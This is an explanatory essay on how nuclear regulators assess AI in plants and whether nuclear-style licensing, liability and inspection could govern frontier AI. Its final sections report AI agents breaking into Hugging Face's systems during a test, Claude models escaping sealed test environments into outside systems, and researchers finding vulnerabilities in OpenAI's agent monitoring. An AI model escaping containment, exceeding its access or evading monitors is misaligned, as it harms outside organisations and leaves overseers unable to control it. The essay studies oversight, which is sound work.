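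The regulations themselves contain fewer obstacles. Most specify what must happen and leave open whether a person or a machine does it. The institute found two areas where the rules require models based on physics: calculating emergency core cooling and calculating how well metal resists fracture. A model that only learned patterns from past data would not meet those requirements.

The NRC now describes its framework as "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, with some areas that may need clarification. That is fair if it means that few rules forbid AI, but the institute also found the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating calculations made with AI. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, told an NRC workshop that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. Reviewers with a fixed deadline may then have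 to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

Dennis's working group considered nine ways to respond and preferred technical reports, guides for staff and a single guide covering all uses of AI. New regulations and leaving everything unchanged were among its least preferred options. Guidance is easier to revise than regulations as the technology changes, but a company can propose another way to comply. In May 2026, the NRC was still looking for a contractor to list how the industry used AI and draft a framework for evaluating it, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026).

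Most of what regulators have written specifically about AI is therefore advice:

| Document | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Regulations and licence conditions | Binding, whether or not the operator uses AI |
| NRC regulatory guides | Advice on acceptable ways to comply |
| The three regulators' principles | Neither requirements nor guidance |
| The NRC's gap review and working group | Research and recommendations to the agency |
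| ONR's sandbox report | Research findings; not a formal regulatory position |
| RegLab reports | Findings from an international exercise |

Although there are no rules specific to AI, an operator's existing duties still apply when it uses AI. In Britain, it must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and ONR says the operator remains legally accountable even if a supplier built the AI.

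### RegLab's mock safety case

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs an exercise called RegLab, in which regulators, operators and developers work through a hypothetical use of AI long before anyone asks for permission to install it. The first round ran from August to October 2025 and involved organisations from seven countries, including the United States, France and Japan, according to the NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025).

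The participants chose an AI that would watch live plant data for signs of trouble. They described the problem it was meant to solve and how a plant would use it, then wrote a mock safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The mock case also covered security, environmental protection and safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The participants examined it over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

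One difficulty was explainability, or whether people can tell why the AI gave its answer. In *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the NEA says participants considered explainability essential but not sufficient where a mistake could seriously affect safety. A clear explanation can still mislead people. If the AI reports that a pump is healthy because its temperature is normal, an engineer can follow the reasoning, but the conclusion may be wrong if the thermometer has failed.

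The participants therefore wanted other barriers too. A physics model or a set of fixed rules could check the AI's output, or the AI could serve only as a second opinion on conventional analysis. They also suggested strictly limiting the AI's use to the conditions covered by its training data, and having that data checked independently.

They also considered whether an operator could use the AI to justify running closer to the plant's safety limits, which could make a harmless use dangerous. Suppose a plant runs 10 degrees below a temperature limit, and its managers reduce the margin to 3 degrees because monitoring has improved. A 5-degree error that would have been harmless before would now take the plant past the limit. A tool approved as an extra check would need a new review before anyone used it to reduce a margin.

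Regulators might also gain access to live plant data, which could help them notice trouble sooner. Participants worried that this access might shift legal responsibility. After an accident, an operator could argue that the regulator had seen the same readings and done nothing.

RegLab tested an argument rather than a working system, so it produced no error rate. It is useful because it can identify missing evidence before a company spends heavily on a product. The participants recommended developing standards for testing AI and setting clearer limits on where to use it. The second round included a workshop in South Korea in May 2026 on AI agents that plan maintenance with or without human supervision. A public report on the findings will follow, according to the NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026).

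### Two British proposals

ONR's sandbox was similar but examined two applications that British nuclear companies were already exploring. One would use AI to look for defects in images of components, such as X-rays of welds. The other would use it to sort radioactive waste more precisely, so that less of it needed expensive storage. Both involve AI that learns one task from labelled examples. This kind of AI is easier to check than a general-purpose language model because a person can look at the same image.

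ONR found no fundamental reason why either proposal would be incompatible with British regulation, but it did not approve them. Whether they are safe enough will depend on the detailed designs. Good manufacturing produces few defects, which leaves few examples for training or testing the AI. To show with 95 percent confidence that the AI misses fewer than one defect in 100, engineers would need to test it on about 300 defects without a miss. If one weld in 1,000 is defective, they would have to examine about 300,000 welds to find that many. They could add artificial defects, but these might be easier or harder for the AI to recognise than real ones.

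The project's stated aim was to speed up the use of AI in nuclear installations, and a government office that wants regulators to support growth funded it. Staff who have helped a company develop an idea may be reluctant to reject it later. ONR responds that a separate, independent team will make any licensing decision. This is a sensible safeguard, provided that team can ask for evidence not considered in the sandbox.

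### Why testing alone is not enough

Suppose an AI has to shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, and its designers claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row would be

(1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

After 10,000 tests, this is still about 37 percent, so a system that only just misses the standard could easily have a perfect record. The chance falls to 5 percent when

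*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

It therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the claim with 95 percent confidence. If the system fails once, it takes about 47,000 tests in total. In practice, engineers would probably correct the fault that caused the failure and then have to start counting again, because they would be testing a new version of the system.

If each of the 95 American commercial reactors needed the function once a year, it would take more than 300 years to see 30,000 demands in real operation. One simulator running day and night, at ten minutes per test, could complete the same number in about seven months.

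Choosing the tests is the hard part, because the calculation applies only if they cover the same conditions, in the same proportions, as the demands the plant will face. Suppose 1 percent of real emergencies involve a combination of faults that the simulator never produces, and the AI fails in half of them. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, 50 times the limit, even if it passed every test. The emergencies missing from the simulator are likely to be ones nobody foresaw, such as the sequences missing from the NRC's risk models.

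The three regulators go further and consider it "impossible to gain any significant assurance of an AI system's safety from testing alone". They reason that most AI systems have far too many internal states to test. Complexity does not invalidate the calculation, which ignores the system's internal workings and needs only representative tests. But engineers usually supplement testing by reading through a system's logic. They can do this for a simple device that stops the reactor above a certain pressure, and so work out what it will do in conditions they have never tried, but not for a neural network containing millions of numbers.

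Test results can also go out of date if developers retrain the AI, or if the plant changes until new readings no longer resemble the training data. ONR suggests judging how much each change affects the earlier evidence, since not every change needs full retesting. A system that keeps learning during operation would need this assessment continually.

### How separate protection reduces the burden

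The burden is much smaller if a conventional system can stop the reactor whatever the AI does. Suppose an AI adjusts the reactor's power, and a simple, separate system shuts the reactor down if the temperature gets too high. The company wants both to fail together less than once in a million demands. If the AI had to meet that standard alone, it would need about 3 million tests without a failure. But suppose the shutdown system fails only once in 10,000 demands, for reasons unrelated to the AI. The AI then needs to fail no more than once in 100, because

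1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000.

That takes about 300 tests without a failure, one ten-thousandth of the original number.

The saving depends on keeping the AI and the shutdown system separate. If both read the same thermometer, a fault in it could give both a wrong temperature. The shutdown system should have its own sensors and power supply, and the AI should have no way to change the shutdown system's settings. Engineers can also put a conventional device between the AI and the machinery to block any command outside a safe range.

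Even when an AI is well separated from a plant's protection systems, it can increase risk by causing them to be needed more often. The three regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can shut down the reactor and place a demand on its safety systems. If demands rose from one a year to three, and the protection failed once in 10,000 demands, the yearly chance of a failed shutdown would triple to 3 in 10,000, even though the AI was not connected to the reactor.

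In some cases, no conventional system could act quickly enough to prevent harm. Research for ONR in 2026 found that nobody had yet identified a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It also found that AI combined with other technology could work in a wide range of nuclear applications. ONR is seeing signs that good system design may make an adequate safety argument possible for some of them.

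### Whether people will catch the mistakes

Many proposed uses of AI rely on a person to check its output. That person may trust it too little and ignore good advice, or trust it too much and stop checking. Reactor operators learn to trust their gauges because the gauges are reliable and usually fail in obvious ways, but an AI's wrong answer can look just like a right one.

A more accurate tool can lead to more undetected errors if engineers check its answers less carefully. Suppose one tool gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, and engineers, knowing this, catch 95 percent of the errors. That leaves 0.5 percent of all its answers wrong and unnoticed. A better tool gets only 2 percent wrong, but because it is usually right, engineers relax and catch only 60 percent of the errors. That leaves 0.8 percent of its answers wrong and unnoticed.

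These figures are made up, and the three regulators do not estimate how often people over-trust AI. A simulator experiment can measure this by giving some crews AI advice containing planted errors, giving other crews the same emergencies without the advice, and comparing how many wrong actions each group takes. Researchers would need about 60 planted errors in each group to reliably distinguish crews that catch 90 percent of errors from crews that catch 70 percent. A short experiment could still underestimate the problem, since people may become careless only after months of good advice.

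People may also lose the skills they need for checking. Adelard, a consultancy that worked on the research for ONR, lists over-reliance and "skill fade" among the risks. An engineer who has written safety analyses for 20 years may notice at once that an AI's answer is implausible, while someone who has only edited AI drafts may not. The first group to use AI could therefore get better results than later ones, and an early trial would not show the decline. ONR wants safety cases to consider this long-term effect and what happens when the AI is unavailable.

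Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago has tried to reduce the risk with a tool called PRO-AID. A physics-based program identifies the fault, and a language model explains it to the operators. Another program limits what the language model can say, which the developers claim "acts to eliminate hallucinations", or made-up statements, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. This is better than letting a language model diagnose a reactor by itself. But if the physics-based program identifies the wrong fault, the language model will still explain that fault clearly. Operators would still need to see the original readings beside the explanation, because they may find it more convincing than a code on a screen.

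### Writing a safety case with a language model

Developers hope that AI will shorten licensing. In an Energy Department demonstration, a tool from the company Everstar drafted one chapter of an NRC licence application, according to Nuclear News. At an NRC workshop in 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory presented joint work titled "Accelerating Nuclear Licensing with AI".

The NRC expects to benefit too. In *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, Flanders writes that the agency is developing or already introducing generative AI for uses that include reviewing licence renewals, increases in reactor power and repeat orders of advanced designs. The NRC also hopes that SimplifAI will preserve some of the knowledge of departing staff. That would be useful because the agency has lost many of its most experienced people, though someone still has to judge whether the reasoning in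 an old document applies to a new reactor. In Britain, ONR's innovation lead told Hall, in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, that the regulator is testing whether language models can help inspectors find important information in safety cases, while leaving decisions to the inspectors.

A tool's drafting time is a poor measure of the time it saves. If engineers take 30 days to write a chapter, and an AI drafts it in one day but they take 20 days to check it, the tool saves 9 days. If they check less to save more time, they may leave in mistakes that they would not have made themselves.

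Guerra and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raise a more basic objection, that engineers find faults by writing the safety case, so automating the writing could remove part of the safety work. For example, an engineer explaining how a plant would keep its pumps running during a flood might trace the power cables and discover that both backup supplies pass through the same basement. A language model given documents that describe the supplies as independent might repeat that claim convincingly, and the application would be complete without anyone having traced the cables.

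This argument is strong for hazard analysis but weaker for other parts of an application, such as site descriptions, lists of standards and material repeated from earlier documents. Engineers probably learn little from copying these out. An AI might also find faults that tired people miss, such as a pump listed with different capacities in two chapters. The 1975 safety report for Chernobyl's Unit 4 left out a required list of departures from the rules. Software could easily flag such an omission, but it could not have made the Soviet regulator act on the warning.

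Software that checks only the submitted documents would have missed the false earthquake data for Hamaoka, because the data were consistent. If AI saves reviewers time on paperwork, the safest use of that time would be to repeat more of the applicants' calculations, but a regulator under pressure to license faster may simply finish sooner.

Researchers could test Guerra and Khlaaf's objection directly by planting faults in a reactor design and giving it to two groups of engineers, one writing the safety analysis from scratch and the other starting from an AI draft. If both groups found the same faults, the objection would be much weaker. If the second group finished sooner but missed more faults, the AI draft would have saved time but reduced safety.

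### When many plants rely on the same model

A shared AI could give a small operator the same help as a large one, and when someone finds a mistake, the developer can correct it for everybody. According to the NRC's workshop programmes, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's peer-review body, has presented plans or work on a "centralized" AI model for the industry, and the Electric Power Research Institute is developing a virtual assistant.

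The same tool can also give every plant that uses it the same bad advice. If it underestimates how quickly a type of valve wears out, many plants may postpone the same repair, and their backup valves may fail for the same reason. The three regulators warn of such common-cause failures in AI used at several reactor sites. An operator could install each update at one plant first and compare the results before using it elsewhere. It could also keep a different method, such as a fixed inspection schedule, for the most important equipment.

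Licensing has a similar problem. If a company uses a language model to draft its application and the NRC uses the same model, or one trained on similar material, to review it, both may miss the same error. Researchers can measure the overlap by giving both tools documents with planted mistakes. If each tool misses 10 percent of the mistakes and nearly 10 percent get past both, the second tool catches almost nothing that the first missed. To test the right models, researchers would need the companies and the NRC to disclose which ones they use.

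A central body could reduce the danger by requiring different tools for drafting and review, and by collecting error reports from every plant. It could also increase it by choosing one model for the whole industry and its regulator.

AI also creates security risks. Someone could tamper with the data a system learns from, or with software from an outside supplier, and a model used at many plants would be a more attractive target. ONR wants operators to keep track of where their data, models and software come from. The NRC's planned research will compare the security risks of AI with its existing cybersecurity guidance to find gaps. A separate shutdown system that accepts no commands from the AI also limits the damage an attacker could do through the AI.

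## Whether the nuclear model could govern AI itself

A nuclear plant that uses AI still answers to its regulator, which can close the plant if the software makes it unsafe. No US agency licenses the companies that build general-purpose AI models, and some researchers want to create one modeled on nuclear regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern weapons and treaties, but the most relevant group here is fairly new and deals with safety rules within a country.

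### What advocates would carry over

Some advocates would put the burden of proof on the developer. In a 2024 paper on "affirmative safety" that Hatz describes, Wasil and colleagues propose that developers show that certain risks stay below preset limits. Somebody has to judge the evidence, so the proposal leads naturally to a licence before use. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that developers could present their evidence in a safety case, as nuclear operators do.

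Several researchers in Hatz's review want a single outside body to audit developers or respond to incidents. Others would have private auditors check a company's management and security, and a public body test its models for the most serious dangers. Ortega proposes a system for reporting and investigating incidents, in which developers decide in advance which incidents are reportable. Trout draws on nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it can owe, and requires insurance or government backing. In September 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, somewhat like the NRC's resident inspectors.

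The most centralised proposals are international. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a RAND study that Hatz cites. Some AI researchers have revived the idea of international control. The plan's failure is evidence that rivals are hard to persuade, but it doesn't show whether such a monopoly would have been safe.

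Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology overlook some of the analogy's uses, such as showing what would not work. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but copying nuclear licensing is harder to justify, because a government would need the conditions that made licensing workable for reactors.

### Which of the conditions AI meets

| Condition | Reactors | General-purpose AI | Does AI meet it? |
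|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable harm | Radiation dose | No common unit | No |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Advanced chips, but anyone can copy a finished model | Disputed |
| Slow design change | Designs last for decades | Models can change every week | No |
| Few sites | About 440 reactors | A few leading developers, but a vast number of users | Only for development |
| Long operating record | Over 20,000 reactor-years | Many uses, but of models that keep changing | Partly |

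Dose is useful to a regulator because instruments can detect it long before anyone falls ill, and because doses from different sources add up. AI can contribute to fraud, computer break-ins and weapons development, which have no common unit. Developers rely instead on evaluations, in which they give a model questions or tasks and study its responses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that such tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said the results become less reliable as testing moves from a single model to groups of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

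This makes affirmative safety difficult to apply. Suppose a government required each developer to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 per year, the same as the NRC's goal for core damage. Confirming that from experience alone would take about 30,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 6,000 years with five companies. Nuclear engineers can use probabilistic risk assessment instead, but AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Kierans and colleagues compare a reactor meltdown to an AI system escaping human control, but acknowledge that the causes and likelihood of such a disaster can seem unclear.

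The dispute over materials is about computer chips. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so a government could track them somewhat as it tracks uranium. One study in Hatz's review argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty would be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Another, by Sastry and colleagues, also favours controlling chips but notes two weaknesses in the comparison. Inspectors can't find chips by their radiation, because they emit none, and a trained model is a file. A thief could run a stolen model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, whereas stolen reactor plans are no use without fuel.

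The pace of change is a problem for licensing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. During an 18-month review, the deadline the NRC now has for new reactors, the cost would fall by a factor of

10^1.5 ≈ 32.

By the time the first developer had its licence, others might be able to build something similar for 3 percent of the original cost.

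A regulator could partly avoid this by licensing the company instead of each model. Ball opposes a central regulator, but he also thinks rules should apply to companies, because models change too often. Reactor licences already let operators make minor changes without asking the NRC first, but operators need its approval for changes that could undermine the safety analysis. With AI, it is difficult to decide which changes are minor, because an update can give a model abilities that its developer did not expect.

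One advantage AI has over reactors is that evidence about common failures accumulates quickly. If people used a service a million times a day and nothing went wrong for three days, that would support a failure rate below one in a million uses with 95 percent confidence. But the next update could change the rate, and the calculation assumes that somebody would notice every failure. The result is also little evidence of how the service would handle rare situations that have not yet come up.

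### When a licence would have to start

A licence that applied only to public release would miss much of the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models also escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

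Ordinary use inside a company can be risky too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not detected, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

Reactor operators need permission before they load fuel, well before they sell any electricity. An equivalent rule for AI would require a company to get permission before it gives a powerful new model access to the internet or lets it act inside the company's own systems. This would address Kierans and colleagues' concern that companies may use their best models internally for long periods where no regulator can see them. But it would intrude much more on a company's research than a check before release, and every delay would slow work that is mostly harmless.

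### Who should pay for misuse

Liability depends less on measurement, because a court can wait until someone has been harmed. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should be responsible for harm from their systems even when other people misuse them. Ball takes the opposite view. He compares AI to electricity, and nobody can sue a power company for a crime that a customer used its electricity to commit.

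Both are right about nuclear power. A plant's owner may have to answer for a saboteur who gets past weak security, but not for a fraud committed on a computer that runs on the plant's electricity. The nuclear precedent is therefore a good argument for holding a developer responsible if thieves steal a poorly protected model. It is less useful for deciding how far a developer should answer for what its paying customers do. An AI company can often see what its customers ask for and refuse dangerous requests. A power company cannot, which is a reason to expect more of the AI company. Developers that let anyone download their models give up most of this control.

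The cap on liability is also harder to justify for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of compensating victims. A cap without such an arrangement would protect developers and leave victims to bear the loss.

### The case against a central AI regulator

A central regulator could collect incident reports from every developer, employ specialists and order a company to stop. Ball argues that having one would still be a mistake. His first reason is the risk of regulatory capture, for which Fukushima is some evidence.

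Ball's second reason has no close nuclear parallel. AI could compete with doctors, lawyers, teachers and journalists, and each group could press a central regulator to protect its members' jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check an AI's answers. Such a rule might sometimes improve safety, but it could also just keep out a cheap competitor. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle these conflicts openly.

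A government could also misuse a central regulator. Trump's orders to the NRC show how quickly a president can change the priorities of an agency that Congress designed to be independent. Governments would be more tempted to misuse an AI regulator, since its decisions could affect what people read and write as well as their safety.

Ball also expects government to be slow and short of money. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces chip export limits that both parties support, yet he reports that it has outdated computers and too little funding. This is a serious problem, but governments can reduce it. The NRC charges companies for its work, though Congress still sets its budget. Ball notes that the American and British AI safety institutes managed to hire capable experts.

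His alternative is a market in regulation:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards.
2. An AI company may choose one of them, or none.
3. The private body audits the company every year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. A certified company is protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
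5. If a private body is careless, the commission can withdraw its licence, and every company it certified loses this protection.

Ball recognises that companies might choose the most lenient body, and the last step is meant to discourage this. But the commission might hesitate to take that step, as NRC staff did over Davis-Besse. If one lenient body certified the three largest developers, withdrawing its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once. Ball also expects the private bodies to recruit from AI companies, so some staff could have a financial interest in the companies they check. He suggests making staff sell their shares and limiting how many can come from the industry.

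The incentive to join is also weakest for some of the companies that most need checking. Suppose a large developer and a small one each face a 1 percent chance per year of causing $10 billion of harm. The large one would pay an average of $100 million a year. The small one is worth only $500 million and cannot pay more than that, so its average cost is $5 million a year. If certification costs $20 million a year, only the large developer has a financial reason to join.

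Letting companies choose between certification and ordinary liability would show which one they prefer, though Ball presents it as a fair test of which works better. People harmed by a misused model have no say in that choice, and under his scheme they could lose the right to sue the developer.

### How AI companies influence their own oversight

AI companies can influence whether there is a regulator at all, whereas most nuclear regulators existed long before anyone accused them of being captured by the industry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies do this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems politicians pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly worried that companies would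 bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

The interviews are evidence of what the experts believe, but the experts may have overestimated the companies' power. To show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a researcher would have to connect particular policies to what the companies had sought.

The 2026 negotiations over outside evaluators are more direct evidence of company influence, though over private agreements rather than law. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

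Money could also influence evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties. Nuclear regulation has some of the same problem, since the NRC collects fees from the companies it oversees, but a reactor owner cannot switch to a different regulator.

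Staff who talk to evaluators may also have reason to worry. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious, and inspections depend heavily on what staff are willing to say.

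### Who can compel a company to stop

| Arrangement in 2026 | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Who can compel a stop |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluators at Anthropic | Resident inspectors | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Short specialist inspections | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| White House accord | Industry peer review | Nobody outside each company |
| EU AI Act | A national regulator | The European Commission, within the EU market |

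The access given to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is the closest to a resident inspector's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally protected documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

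According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner or a resident inspector works for a body that can punish the company, while METR can only publish its findings. Publishing them can still put some pressure on the company, because customers, investors and politicians can react.

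OpenAI's agreements are narrower. On 16 November it signed up METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's first study lasts six weeks, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. None of the studies examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though checking that kind of compliance is a basic part of a nuclear inspector's job.

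The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. There is no government-appointed auditor and no standard way to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

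The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. This resembles the work of INPO, the American nuclear industry's peer-review body. But INPO has an insurer and the NRC to back up its advice, and the accord has no equivalent of either.

US officials have some power over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating them and could ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices, under a law that was not written for AI safety. OpenAI also made safety commitments to state attorneys general when it restructured. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), these left OpenAI's non-profit parent in control of safety decisions. The parent could therefore order a stop, but it is part of the same organisation and has fewer reasons to be strict than an outside regulator.

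The European Union has gone furthest towards a regulator with legal power. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Kierans and colleagues note that the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and require a company to restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

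The Commission can stop sales, but developers do not need a licence before selling, so it usually has to find a problem before it can act. It also has little power over a model that an American company is still testing in the United States. A rule that covers only models on the market might not have prevented the July break-in, which happened before any sale.

### The incidents of 2026 as an early record

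Nuclear regulators learn from events that harm nobody, and the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 could be used in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of what happened and brought in METR to investigate. American Banker reported that Anthropic blamed its models' failure to distinguish simulated systems from real ones, and said it would tighten security around its tests and monitor them more closely. OpenAI designed new tests based on the failures it had seen during internal use. A good nuclear operator would respond similarly after a near miss.

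Nuclear-style reporting would have added a legal duty to report and a deadline, such as the 48 business hours French operators have. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend, and the victim, Hugging Face, reported the attack to law enforcement. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. If Anthropic had noticed and reported the first of them in the spring, a central body could have told every developer to check that its test environments were sealed. OpenAI might then have found its weaknesses before July.

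A common system would also make it possible to compare companies. Suppose one developer reports three break-ins in a million agent runs, and another reports one in 100,000. The second developer's rate is more than three times as high, even though it reported fewer break-ins. Nuclear statistics account for differences in operating time by counting reactor-years. AI companies would have to report how many agents they ran, for how long and with what access, which they may regard as commercially sensitive.

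Reporting rules cannot help with incidents that nobody notices. According to a notice METR published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Some incidents may therefore be missing from the record, and better monitoring could raise the count, as it did at French nuclear plants, even if the systems were no less safe. A regulator that punished companies for every report would discourage honest reporting, so it would do better to save its heaviest penalties for concealment.
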